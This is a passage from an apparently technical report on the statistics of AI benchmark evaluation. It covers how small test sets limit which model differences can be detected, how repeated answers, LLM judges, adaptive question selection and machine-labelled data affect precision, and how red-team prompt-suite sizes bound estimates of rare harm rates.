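The table lists the top entries on six test sets. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks at the command line. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written academic questions, many in mathematics and science.

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and the 2.1 scores from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Terminal-Bench's developers published the mathematics scores. The SWE-bench scores, from June, come from R&D World (2026) and the exam scores from Vellum's blog, both of which reproduce Anthropic's figures. The last column gives the Wilson interval for one attempt per task.

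| Test set | Tasks | Top entries | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% | 2.0 | 55% to 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Claude Opus 5.5 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra 87.27% | 0.4 | 79% to 93% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, mathematics | about 14 | Claude Fable 5 33.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 31.4% | 1.9 | 15% to 59% |
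| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Claude Mythos 5 95.5%, Claude Mythos Preview 93.9% | 1.6 | 93.3% to 97.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Claude Mythos 5 80.3%, Claude Mythos Preview 77.8% | 2.5 | 77.3% to 83.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 63.8% | 1.2 | 63.1% to 66.8% |

The SWE-bench rows leave out Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and scored within half a point of it. The mathematics row assumes that the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science are spread evenly over its five domains.

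In every row, the second entry's score lies inside the first entry's interval. On the small sets, the gaps amount to very few successes. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, so Kimi leads by 133 successes to 129, out of 198 attempts each. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores are consistent with 234 and 233 successes out of 267 attempts each, a lead of one.

A paired test might still separate the top entries on the three larger sets. The gap would be significant if the two models disagreed on no more than about 3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 12% in SWE-bench Pro or 9% in Humanity's Last Exam. The published averages don't show how often the models disagree.

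Without tools, the two Fable models score 60.9% and 57.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a gap of 3.1 points. That gap would be significant even if the models disagreed on half the questions. Of the six test sets, this is the only one large enough to detect a three-point gap under almost any conditions.

Many companies and reporters quote a combined score instead. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. For six of them, the table shows the smallest true gap between two models that the evaluation could detect with 80% power if the models disagreed on 20% of questions and answered each question once.

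| Evaluation | Questions | Answers per question | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 40 | 5 | 19 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software) | 132 | 3 | 11 |
| HLE-Diamond (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 | 2.3 |

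The first four together have 308 tasks and half of the index's weight. On the same assumptions, the gap between two models' index scores has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points from chance in those four alone. The repeated answers make the margin somewhat smaller, but a one-point lead on the index is still weak evidence that one model is better.

### Seven agent benchmarks

Srinivasan and Menzies, whose 6/n floor appears earlier in this report, used real results to measure what differences such sets can detect. They extracted 58,197 records of agents' task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs. After removing incomplete data, they had 262 runs, each a complete pass of an agent through one of seven benchmarks.

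They compared every pair of runs with the exact McNemar test. Because there were 5,371 pairs, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false differences to 5% of those declared significant. They also ran simulations, based on how often the agents actually disagreed, to estimate the true gap needed for 80% power without the correction.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap that can be significant (points) | Gap needed for 80% power (points) | Pairs not separated |
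|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 40% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 68% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 100% |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 32% |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 80% |
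| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 100% |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs were 15.2 points apart, but the exact test requires a difference of at least 18.2 points for significance. No pair of runs could have differed significantly, even without the correction. On SciCode, the gap between the best and worst runs exactly equaled that benchmark's minimum for significance.

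The number of tasks explains most of this, though not all. TAU-bench has more tasks than CORE-Bench but needs a larger gap, because its agents succeed on different tasks more often.

The uncertainty can make it hard to tell whether paying more for an agent buys better accuracy. On the 48 software tasks, the top run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, but the gap of 14.6 percentage points was not significant after the correction. Srinivasan and Menzies also ranked the runs by cost and kept only those more accurate than every cheaper run. They compared each remaining run with the next more expensive one, and 27 of the 35 differences were not significant.

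Some of these pairs probably differ, and a larger test set would show it. The full SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so by the square-root rule the smallest gap it could detect is about 6.4 points instead of 20.7. That estimate is optimistic, because many tasks come from the same software projects and the statistical tests treat them as independent.

### Why the sets are so small

The 48 tasks come from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified that the leaderboard uses to save money. Running 34 agents on them cost about $5,400, or $3.31 per attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI lists a cost per task of $0.50 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $3.07 for Claude Fable 5.1. Detecting a two-point gap between models that get different results on 20% of tasks takes about 3,900 tasks. At those prices, that would cost between $2,000 and $12,000 per model, which a company that trains such models can easily afford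 but is a lot for a university group.

Large benchmarks can be expensive to create. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed. It cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. At that price, 3,900 tasks would cost about $15 million. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. With 300 problems, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval about 11 points wide. Some of FrontierMath's 23 categories contain fewer than three problems, so scores for those categories are almost meaningless.

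Developers also remove tasks that have become too easy. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks, and version 4.0 cut eight and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Removing tasks that every model solves doesn't change the result of McNemar's test or its power. The gap between models in percentage points grows, because the same disagreements are a larger share of the remaining tasks. A benchmark of 66 hard tasks can therefore separate models as well as a much larger one whose extra tasks are solved by every model.

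Small test sets can still show large differences. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, the top two entries scored 34.4% and 33.8%, and third place scored 21.1%. The 13-point drop to third place exceeds the floor of about eight points for a set of that size. The 0.6-point gap between first and second is equivalent to less than half a task.

### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Developers often run only part of a large benchmark to save time, for example when checking a model during training. Several research groups have proposed ways to choose the most informative examples, in some cases as few as ten. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether such subsets rank models in the same order as the full benchmark.

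They used the stored answers of 470 models (366 for one benchmark) on four multiple-choice and reasoning benchmarks. They grouped pairs of models by their accuracy gap on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point. For each group, they calculated how often a subset of the benchmark put the two models in the same order as the full benchmark did. The minimum detectable accuracy difference is the smallest gap at which the orders agree at least 80% of the time. They repeated this 50 times for each of seven subset sizes between 10 and 1,000 examples, but stopped at 200 on GPQA, the smallest benchmark.

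With ten examples, no method of choosing them reliably ordered models less than 3 to 6.5 points apart, depending on the benchmark, and most methods needed much larger gaps. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, every method except Anchor Points needed a gap of almost 15 points. Anchor Points groups examples on which models behave alike and picks one from each group. Its advantage disappeared in larger subsets. At about 250 examples, choosing at random did about as well as the more elaborate methods, and all of them could order models two points apart.

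Models of similar strength are harder to order. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 examples, every method needed a gap of at least five points to order two models, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. With 1,000 examples, most methods needed a gap of two points, and 21% of the pairs were still too close. The top model was easier to identify than the order of the models in the middle because it was far ahead of most others.

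This measure is more lenient than the minimum detectable effect from a power analysis. It only requires the right order 80% of the time, which takes a true gap of 0.84 standard errors. Getting a significant result 80% of the time takes a gap of 2.8 standard errors, 3.3 times as large. A subset of 250 examples that can order models two points apart therefore needs a gap of about seven points to reliably show a significant difference.

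### Rare failures

Safety tests often look for rare events. In red teaming, testers give a model prompts designed to make it produce something harmful, and count how often it does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the power of eight published prompt suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

To detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the formula for separate test sets gives 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005², or about 4,670 prompts per model. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs 3,679. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts, which gives the one-sided test a power of 59%. The power is 23% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 15% for the smallest suite, which has 250. If the harm rate were 8%, half of the suites would have enough power to detect a halving.

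These figures assume that the two models' failures are unrelated. If both models get the same prompts and the safer one fails only on prompts that the other also fails, the paired formula gives about 1,570 prompts for a two-sided test, so the largest suite would be big enough. Models from different companies probably fail on different prompts, so the true requirement usually lies between the two figures.

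Showing that one model's harm rate is low takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the true rate is p, the probability of no harmful answers to n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, which is close to 3/n (the "rule of three").

| Prompts, all answered harmlessly | Upper limit for the harm rate | Chance of this result at a true rate of 1% | Chance at a true rate of 0.1% |
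|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.01% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | practically none | under 0.01% |

About 300 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any suite has, and ruling out a 0.01% rate takes about 30,000. A company that releases a model to millions of people may care about rates far below 0.01%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but not for rare, catastrophic ones.

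The harm rates in this analysis are assumptions, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. The 250-prompt suite tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest is a multiple-choice test about safety. More fundamentally, the interval covers only prompts like those in the suite. Someone trying to misuse a model will look for prompts that work, and no number of harmless answers to other prompts can put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers to those.

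Many prompts in a suite are also variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

### Repeated answers to the same question

Miller's split of the variance into a part from the questions and a part from randomness in the answers shows how much repeated attempts help. Let x be the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. Let V be the variance of x across questions, and W the average variance of a single answer, x(1 − x). With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the measured score is

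(V + W/K) / n

More answers per question reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds. Three answers cut the margin by about a quarter, which would reduce the ±11 points for the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leader to about ±8.

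For a comparison of two models, the number of questions needed is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / gap²

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' probabilities of success. Miller assumes that these probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and sets ω² to 1/9. The correct value is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The table uses 1/12.

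| Answers per question | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gap | Detectable gap with 198 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,630 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 730 | 5.7 |

Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect his target gap between two models if each model answers every question an unlimited number of times, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That is enough only if randomness in the answers has been almost eliminated. With one answer per question, detecting the same gap takes more than three times as many questions. For a test of fixed size, he calculates that the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

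Adding new questions is also more efficient than repeating existing ones. In the table, 3,630 questions answered once require 3,630 answers, while 1,700 questions answered three times require 5,100. Repeating makes sense for agent benchmarks because writing a task costs much more than running it.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, researchers can remove W entirely by scoring each answer as the probability the model gives to the right option. Miller advises against the more common shortcut of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, a model with a 55% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 45% chance always gets it wrong. In his example, this triples V from 1/12 to 1/4, so one answer per question is as noisy as before and asking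 the same question again no longer reduces the noise.

An error bar may leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives GPT-6 Astra 87.4% ± 1.8. Terminal-Bench's submission command runs each of the 89 tasks five times, for 445 attempts. Even if all 445 were independent, the 95% margin would be ±3.1 points, and it is larger because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. The ±1.8 probably measures only how much the score varies between runs of the same 89 tasks, in which case it doesn't measure the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

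The two leaderboards also rank GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in opposite orders. GPT-5.5 leads by 83.4% to 83.1% on Terminal-Bench's list, while Fable 5 leads by 83.8% to 83.2% on Snorkel AI's. The software around the model changes the score by more than either gap. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex program and 78.2% with Terminus 2, the benchmark developers' agent program.

When a test collects several answers to each prompt, the report has to state whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur describes Anthropic's test of Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, with five answers to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had a response worse than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts. Users receive individual answers, though, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

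### Which interval to use on a small set

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues argue against using this approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

One simulation covered 80,000 small test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with the true accuracy drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + X, 1 + n − X) distribution for X right answers out of n.

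The approximation did worse with grouped questions and paired comparisons. On small sets of grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. For paired comparisons on small sets, the normal and bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and a Bayesian model of the pairs did better.

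Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees about the bootstrap, advising against it below 100 items. But for paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo found that the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gets worse above about 125 items. Douglas Bonett and Robert Price's adjusted Wald interval had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

For a single score on 100 questions, the choice of confidence interval matters less than the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, the interval is almost 20 points wide, and raising its coverage from 92.5% to 95% makes it only about 10% wider. The choice matters more for scores near 100%, which leading models now reach on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

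### A language model as judge

Programs can test whether a software repair works but can't judge the quality of an essay, so many benchmarks use another language model to grade the answers. The scores then depend on which model does the grading. When Artificial Analysis upgraded the models that grade its index in August 2026, scores rose slightly, though the rankings stayed largely the same.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much of the difference between scores comes from the judge. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and two similar ones. A fourth set consisted of questions chosen because they separated systems well. The judges gave 0 to 5 points and scored every answer three times. The error variance of a system's average score is

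σ²(system × question)/n + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(system × question × judge)/(nJ) + σ²(repeat)/(nJR)

for n questions, J judges and R repeats. The second term describes how much judges differ in which systems they favour. It does not contain n, so more questions cannot reduce it. With one judge, there is a limit to the precision of a comparison, however many questions there are.

On MT-Bench, the smallest significant difference with one judge was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with the full 80. Without the judge term, it would have fallen to 0.39 under the square-root rule. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on this scale, and all were below 0.54.

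That result depends on the choice of judges. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, one judge was reliable enough for two of the four sets at 30 questions, but MT-Bench still needed five. The grading instructions also mattered. On matched questions with eight judges, switching from Anand's general instructions to MT-Bench's own cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. A researcher who only wants to know which system one particular judge prefers can ignore variation between judges, because it isn't an error for that claim.

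Asking the judge which of two answers is better almost removed the disagreement between judges, and one judge was enough. This experiment was smaller, with 11 systems in the final analysis. The comparisons also introduced a bias toward the answer shown first, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always shows the new system first could report a gain that comes entirely from the order. Showing each pair in both orders cancels most of this bias, but one judge and 500 questions could still detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

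Repeated grading can also look more consistent than it is. Anand ran the judges through a service that cached their responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were copies of an earlier answer. The variance between repeats appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

Researchers often check an LLM judge against a few human ratings and, if the two agree well, run significance tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces false differences between equally good systems. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such a judge has little random error, so even a small bias can produce a significant difference. For example, if the judge scores long answers slightly too high, the system that writes longer answers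 will consistently score higher, and adding test questions will make this false difference more significant.

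## What can be done when the test set cannot be made larger?

Test sets can stay small because running an agent on one more task can cost several dollars, an expert's label can cost far more, or a hospital may have no more patients with a rare disease. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by stopping a test early or choosing its questions well. They can supplement a small number of expert labels with machine-made ones, and use cross-validation to test on every case they have. When none of these is possible, they can still avoid reporting differences that the data do not support.

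### Ties and practical margins

A leaderboard can group models that the data cannot separate into tiers instead of ranking them in a strict order. Suppose five models answer the same 1,000 questions and any two disagree on 10% of them, so the gap between any two scores has a standard error of one point. After correcting for all ten comparisons, a gap must be at least 2.7 points to be significant.

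| Model | Accuracy | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | a |
| 2 | 90.2% | a, b |
| 3 | 89.1% | a, b |
| 4 | 88.0% | b |
| 5 | 85.2% | c |

Models that share a letter are tied. Model 1 is clearly better than model 4, but models 2 and 3 are tied with both, so the tiers overlap. The tiers give much the same information as intervals for ranks and fit into an ordinary results table. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends the simpler approach of highlighting every method within the significance bounds of the best one.

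Arawjo compared eight prompts that had a small language model sort support tickets into categories, and treated the results on 120 tickets as the truth. On random samples of 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest score was suboptimal 43% of the time. Intervals corrected for all 28 comparisons ruled out the worst prompt on only 3% of these samples, but on 97% of samples of 80 tickets. They never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 samples. With tiers, a developer who needs one prompt still has to choose among the tied ones, perhaps by price or speed.

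A tie matters less if the possible difference is too small to care about. A company might decide in advance to replace its model only for a gain of at least two points, and then test whether the gain exceeds two points instead of zero. If the true gain is three points and the models disagree on 10% of examples, a one-sided test against zero needs about 690 shared examples for 80% power. A test against the two-point margin needs about 6,180, because the gain exceeds the margin by only one point. Showing that two equally good models are within two points of each other takes about 2,140 examples.

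### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

When every answer costs money, a researcher may want to stop testing once one model is clearly ahead. But checking the results repeatedly with the usual threshold produces more false alarms, because each check is another chance for luck to create a significant gap. With five equally spaced checks and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors at each, two equally good models will appear to differ 14% of the time instead of 5%.

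Sequential tests correct for the extra false alarms that repeated checks cause. Stuart Pocock's method, published in 1977, uses the same threshold at every check, set high enough to keep the false-alarm rate over all the checks together at 5%. For five checks the threshold is 2.41 standard errors. The higher threshold reduces power somewhat, so the researcher has to allow for a larger maximum test set. For a one-point gap at 10% disagreement, the maximum is about 9,650 examples instead of 7,850.

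| True gap | Fixed test | Five checks, average number used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7,850 | about 9,400 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | about 6,300 |
| 2 points | 7,850 | about 2,700 |

Early stopping saves many examples when the gap is larger than the researcher planned for, but uses more examples than a fixed-size test when there is no gap. It also exaggerates the winner's lead. At the first check, after 1,930 examples, the test can end only if the lead is at least 1.7 points, even though the true gap may be one point. The researcher should therefore report an interval that accounts for the repeated checks.

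Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried sequential testing on stored results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that answer questions about images. They drew 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models and added questions in batches of 100 until one model was significantly better or the questions ran out. They found a significant difference in 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% when they used a fixed sample of 200 questions from each of six datasets. Pairs more than two points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions, and pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them.

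The comparison does not show that sequential testing gets more information from each question, because the sequential test could use all 14,400 questions while the fixed sample had only 1,200. A test of fixed size is more powerful per question, as Arviv and colleagues acknowledge, so a fixed test on the full benchmark should separate at least as many pairs. The advantage of the sequential test is that it needs fewer questions overall, since it uses many only on the close pairs.

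Other stopping rules suit other purposes. In the same study, testing whether a new model was at least two points better took 63% of the questions on average, and measuring one model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20%. Precision hardly improved beyond 8,000 questions, and the last 6,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The overall score gives each dataset equal weight, so its precision is limited by the smallest datasets, which have about 1,000 questions each. A small budget for new questions is therefore best spent on those datasets.

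Sequential tests require the questions to be in random order, because the first batch from a benchmark sorted by topic would be unrepresentative. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs of models, so the chance of at least one false difference across a whole leaderboard would be higher than 5%.

### Choosing questions that separate models

Questions that all models answer correctly, or all answer wrongly, cost as much to run as any others but say nothing about which model is better. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way to find the useful ones. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

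P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, which measures how sharply the probability rises with ability. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of many earlier models. The information that a question provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information.

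| Question, for a model with θ = 0 | a | b | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −3 | 95% | 0.045 |
| Well matched | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Well matched and sharp | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |

One question of the last type provides as much information as 22 of the first.

Some methods use this to pick a fixed subset of questions. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) fitted such a model to the answers of earlier language models and grouped similar questions. Taking one question from each group gave them 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Their estimates of newer models' scores on the full test were off by about two points on average. A random sample of 100 would be off by nearly four, so the chosen questions were about as accurate as 350 random ones. An average error of two points is still too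 large to order models one point apart, as the micro-benchmark results also showed.

Adaptive tests choose questions separately for each model. After every answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that gives the most information at that level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted item parameters to the results of 102 language models, then tested six others at many stages of their training. It judged each method by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places for the adaptive test and 20.0 for the alternative method. Against a stronger alternative with 143 questions, the errors were 8.6 and 8.7. The advantage in ranking was therefore largest for very short tests, but the adaptive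 scores also fluctuated much less from one training stage to the next.

For agents, a cruder rule may be enough. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, where two agents are most likely to differ. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the rank correlation between the agents' ranking on the remaining tasks and their ranking on the full benchmark averaged about 0.94. Random subsets of the same size did as well on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (0.98 for both) but worse on CORE-Bench (0.78 against 0.90). The rule failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

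These correlations overstate how reliable the short tests are, because each subset shares chance errors with the full benchmark, which has as few as 45 tasks. Even a subset that matched the full ranking perfectly would repeat any errors in it. Choosing questions well reduces how many questions of a large benchmark must be run, but it cannot make a small benchmark more precise than running all its questions would.

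### Questions chosen with old models

The item parameters are estimated from a particular set of models and may not hold for later ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if every earlier model fails a question, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. A method that favours informative questions will tend to leave that question out, though it may distinguish between the next generation of models. In a simulated training run, Hofmann and colleagues found that the most informative HellaSwag questions were very easy ones at first and very hard ones later, as the model improved.

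How serious this is depends on how much the new models differ from the older ones. The small MMLU set still worked for models released within a few weeks of one another. Ndzomga followed Terminal-Bench for three and a half months, during which 51 agents joined the original 50. The ranking held up, but the choice of tasks got worse over time, and fastest when ability jumped suddenly. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports a more serious failure for a related problem, choosing a few whole benchmarks to predict a model's scores on the rest. In one setting, the newer models were so much better that a prediction could look good just by capturing the overall rise in scores. Once that rise was removed, no selection method beat predicting the average.

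Changes in the questions matter too. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the parameters separately for translations of two benchmarks into up to 11 languages. Difficulty carried over best and discrimination worst, which is a problem because information grows with the square of discrimination.

Maia Polo and colleagues recommend regularly refreshing the questions and parameters with data from newer models. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting tasks again if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. Both add to the cost, as does the initial selection, which Ndzomga estimates requires five to ten agents to complete the full benchmark.

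### Adding machine labels to a few human ones

Sometimes there are plenty of test inputs but few labels, because an expert has to judge each answer. A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small number of human labels to measure those mistakes and subtract them. Let m answers have both human and machine labels, and n others have machine labels only. The estimated accuracy is

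(share the machine marks right among the n) − (average of machine label minus human label among the m)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, and the machine judge errs on 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge will mark about 66% of the answers as right. On the answers that humans also labelled, its marks will average about four points below the human ones, and adding those four points brings the estimate back to 70%.

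*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. With θ for the true accuracy, p for the share the machine marks right and e for its error rate, the formula comes to

p(1 − p)/n + (e − (θ − p)²)/m

The first term shrinks as the machine labels more answers. The second depends on the human labels, and is small if the machine rarely errs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ in both parts of the estimate. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and a good one lowers its variance. For the example, with 200 human labels and 2,000 further machine labels:

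| Method | Estimate centres on | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70% | ±6.4 | 200 |
| Machine labels only, uncorrected | 66% | ±2.1 | none, the estimate is biased |
| Combined | 70% | ±4.8 | about 350 |
| Combined, best weight (λ = 0.68) | 70% | ±4.3 | about 440 |

The uncorrected machine labels have the narrowest interval, and it usually misses the true accuracy. With the best weight, the effective number of human labels is

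m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between machine and human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.60. Even unlimited machine labels would make the 200 human ones worth only about 500.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4, which is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and pointless below 0.2. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain on 5,360 comparisons, because the language model's preferences correlated weakly with human ones. Using only the comparisons where the model and humans tend to agree worked better.

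The better the model under test, the more accurate the judge has to be. Without the weight, the combination beats human labels alone only if the judge's error rate is below 25% for a model with 50% accuracy, and below about 9.5% for one with 90%. With very few human labels, the weight is a noisy estimate, and Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that the weighted method can do worse than human labels alone. Arawjo recommends 30 or more human labels per system and sets 15 as the minimum. People have to label a random sample of the answers. Those answers can't also be used to improve the judge's instructions, because the correction would then underestimate the judge's errors.

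Arawjo illustrates the correction with artificial data. Two versions of a job-interview practice program gave written feedback on 60 practice sessions, and a judge that favoured long answers scored the feedback. The judge put the new, more concise version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale (interval −1.15 to 0.98). Correcting the scores with 15 human-labelled items per version put the new version 1.43 points ahead (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5.

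The same idea works for classifiers. In *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), an annotator model supplies the missing labels, so a hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans could use them to measure a classifier's accuracy more precisely. The method doesn't help if the hospital has no scans beyond its labelled test set.

### Testing on every example

With 500 labelled cases, setting aside a fifth for testing leaves a test set of 100. Cross-validation allows testing on all 500. The researcher divides the cases into, for example, five parts called folds, trains a model on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error due to the test cases falls from ±5.9 points to about ±2.6, but the method requires five training runs instead of one.

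The five results are not independent. Any two of the training sets share three quarters of their cases, and each fold's test cases help to train the other four models. Researchers often ignore this and divide the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds, which makes the error bars too narrow. For k scores with a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

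σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

With ten folds and a standard deviation of four points, the usual formula, which treats fold scores as independent, gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If the correlation between fold scores is 0.1, the true standard error is 1.7 points, and if it is 0.3, the true standard error is 2.4. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds adds more correlated scores and cannot bring the standard error below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed replacing 1/k in the usual formula, where k is the number of folds, with 1/k plus the ratio of test to training cases. This widens the error bars for ten folds by about 45%. Their correction assumes a particular correlation because a single round of cross-validation is not enough to estimate it.

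Raschka advises against a single held-out set when the dataset is small, and recommends two alternatives for comparing learning methods. In nested cross-validation, an inner round of cross-validation chooses each model's settings and an outer round measures its performance, so no case influences the settings of the model it tests. In 5×2 cross-validation, the researcher splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn, so the two training sets within a split do not overlap. Each model then learns from only half the data and will usually be worse than one trained on everything, but this does not distort the comparison if it lowers all the methods' scores equally.

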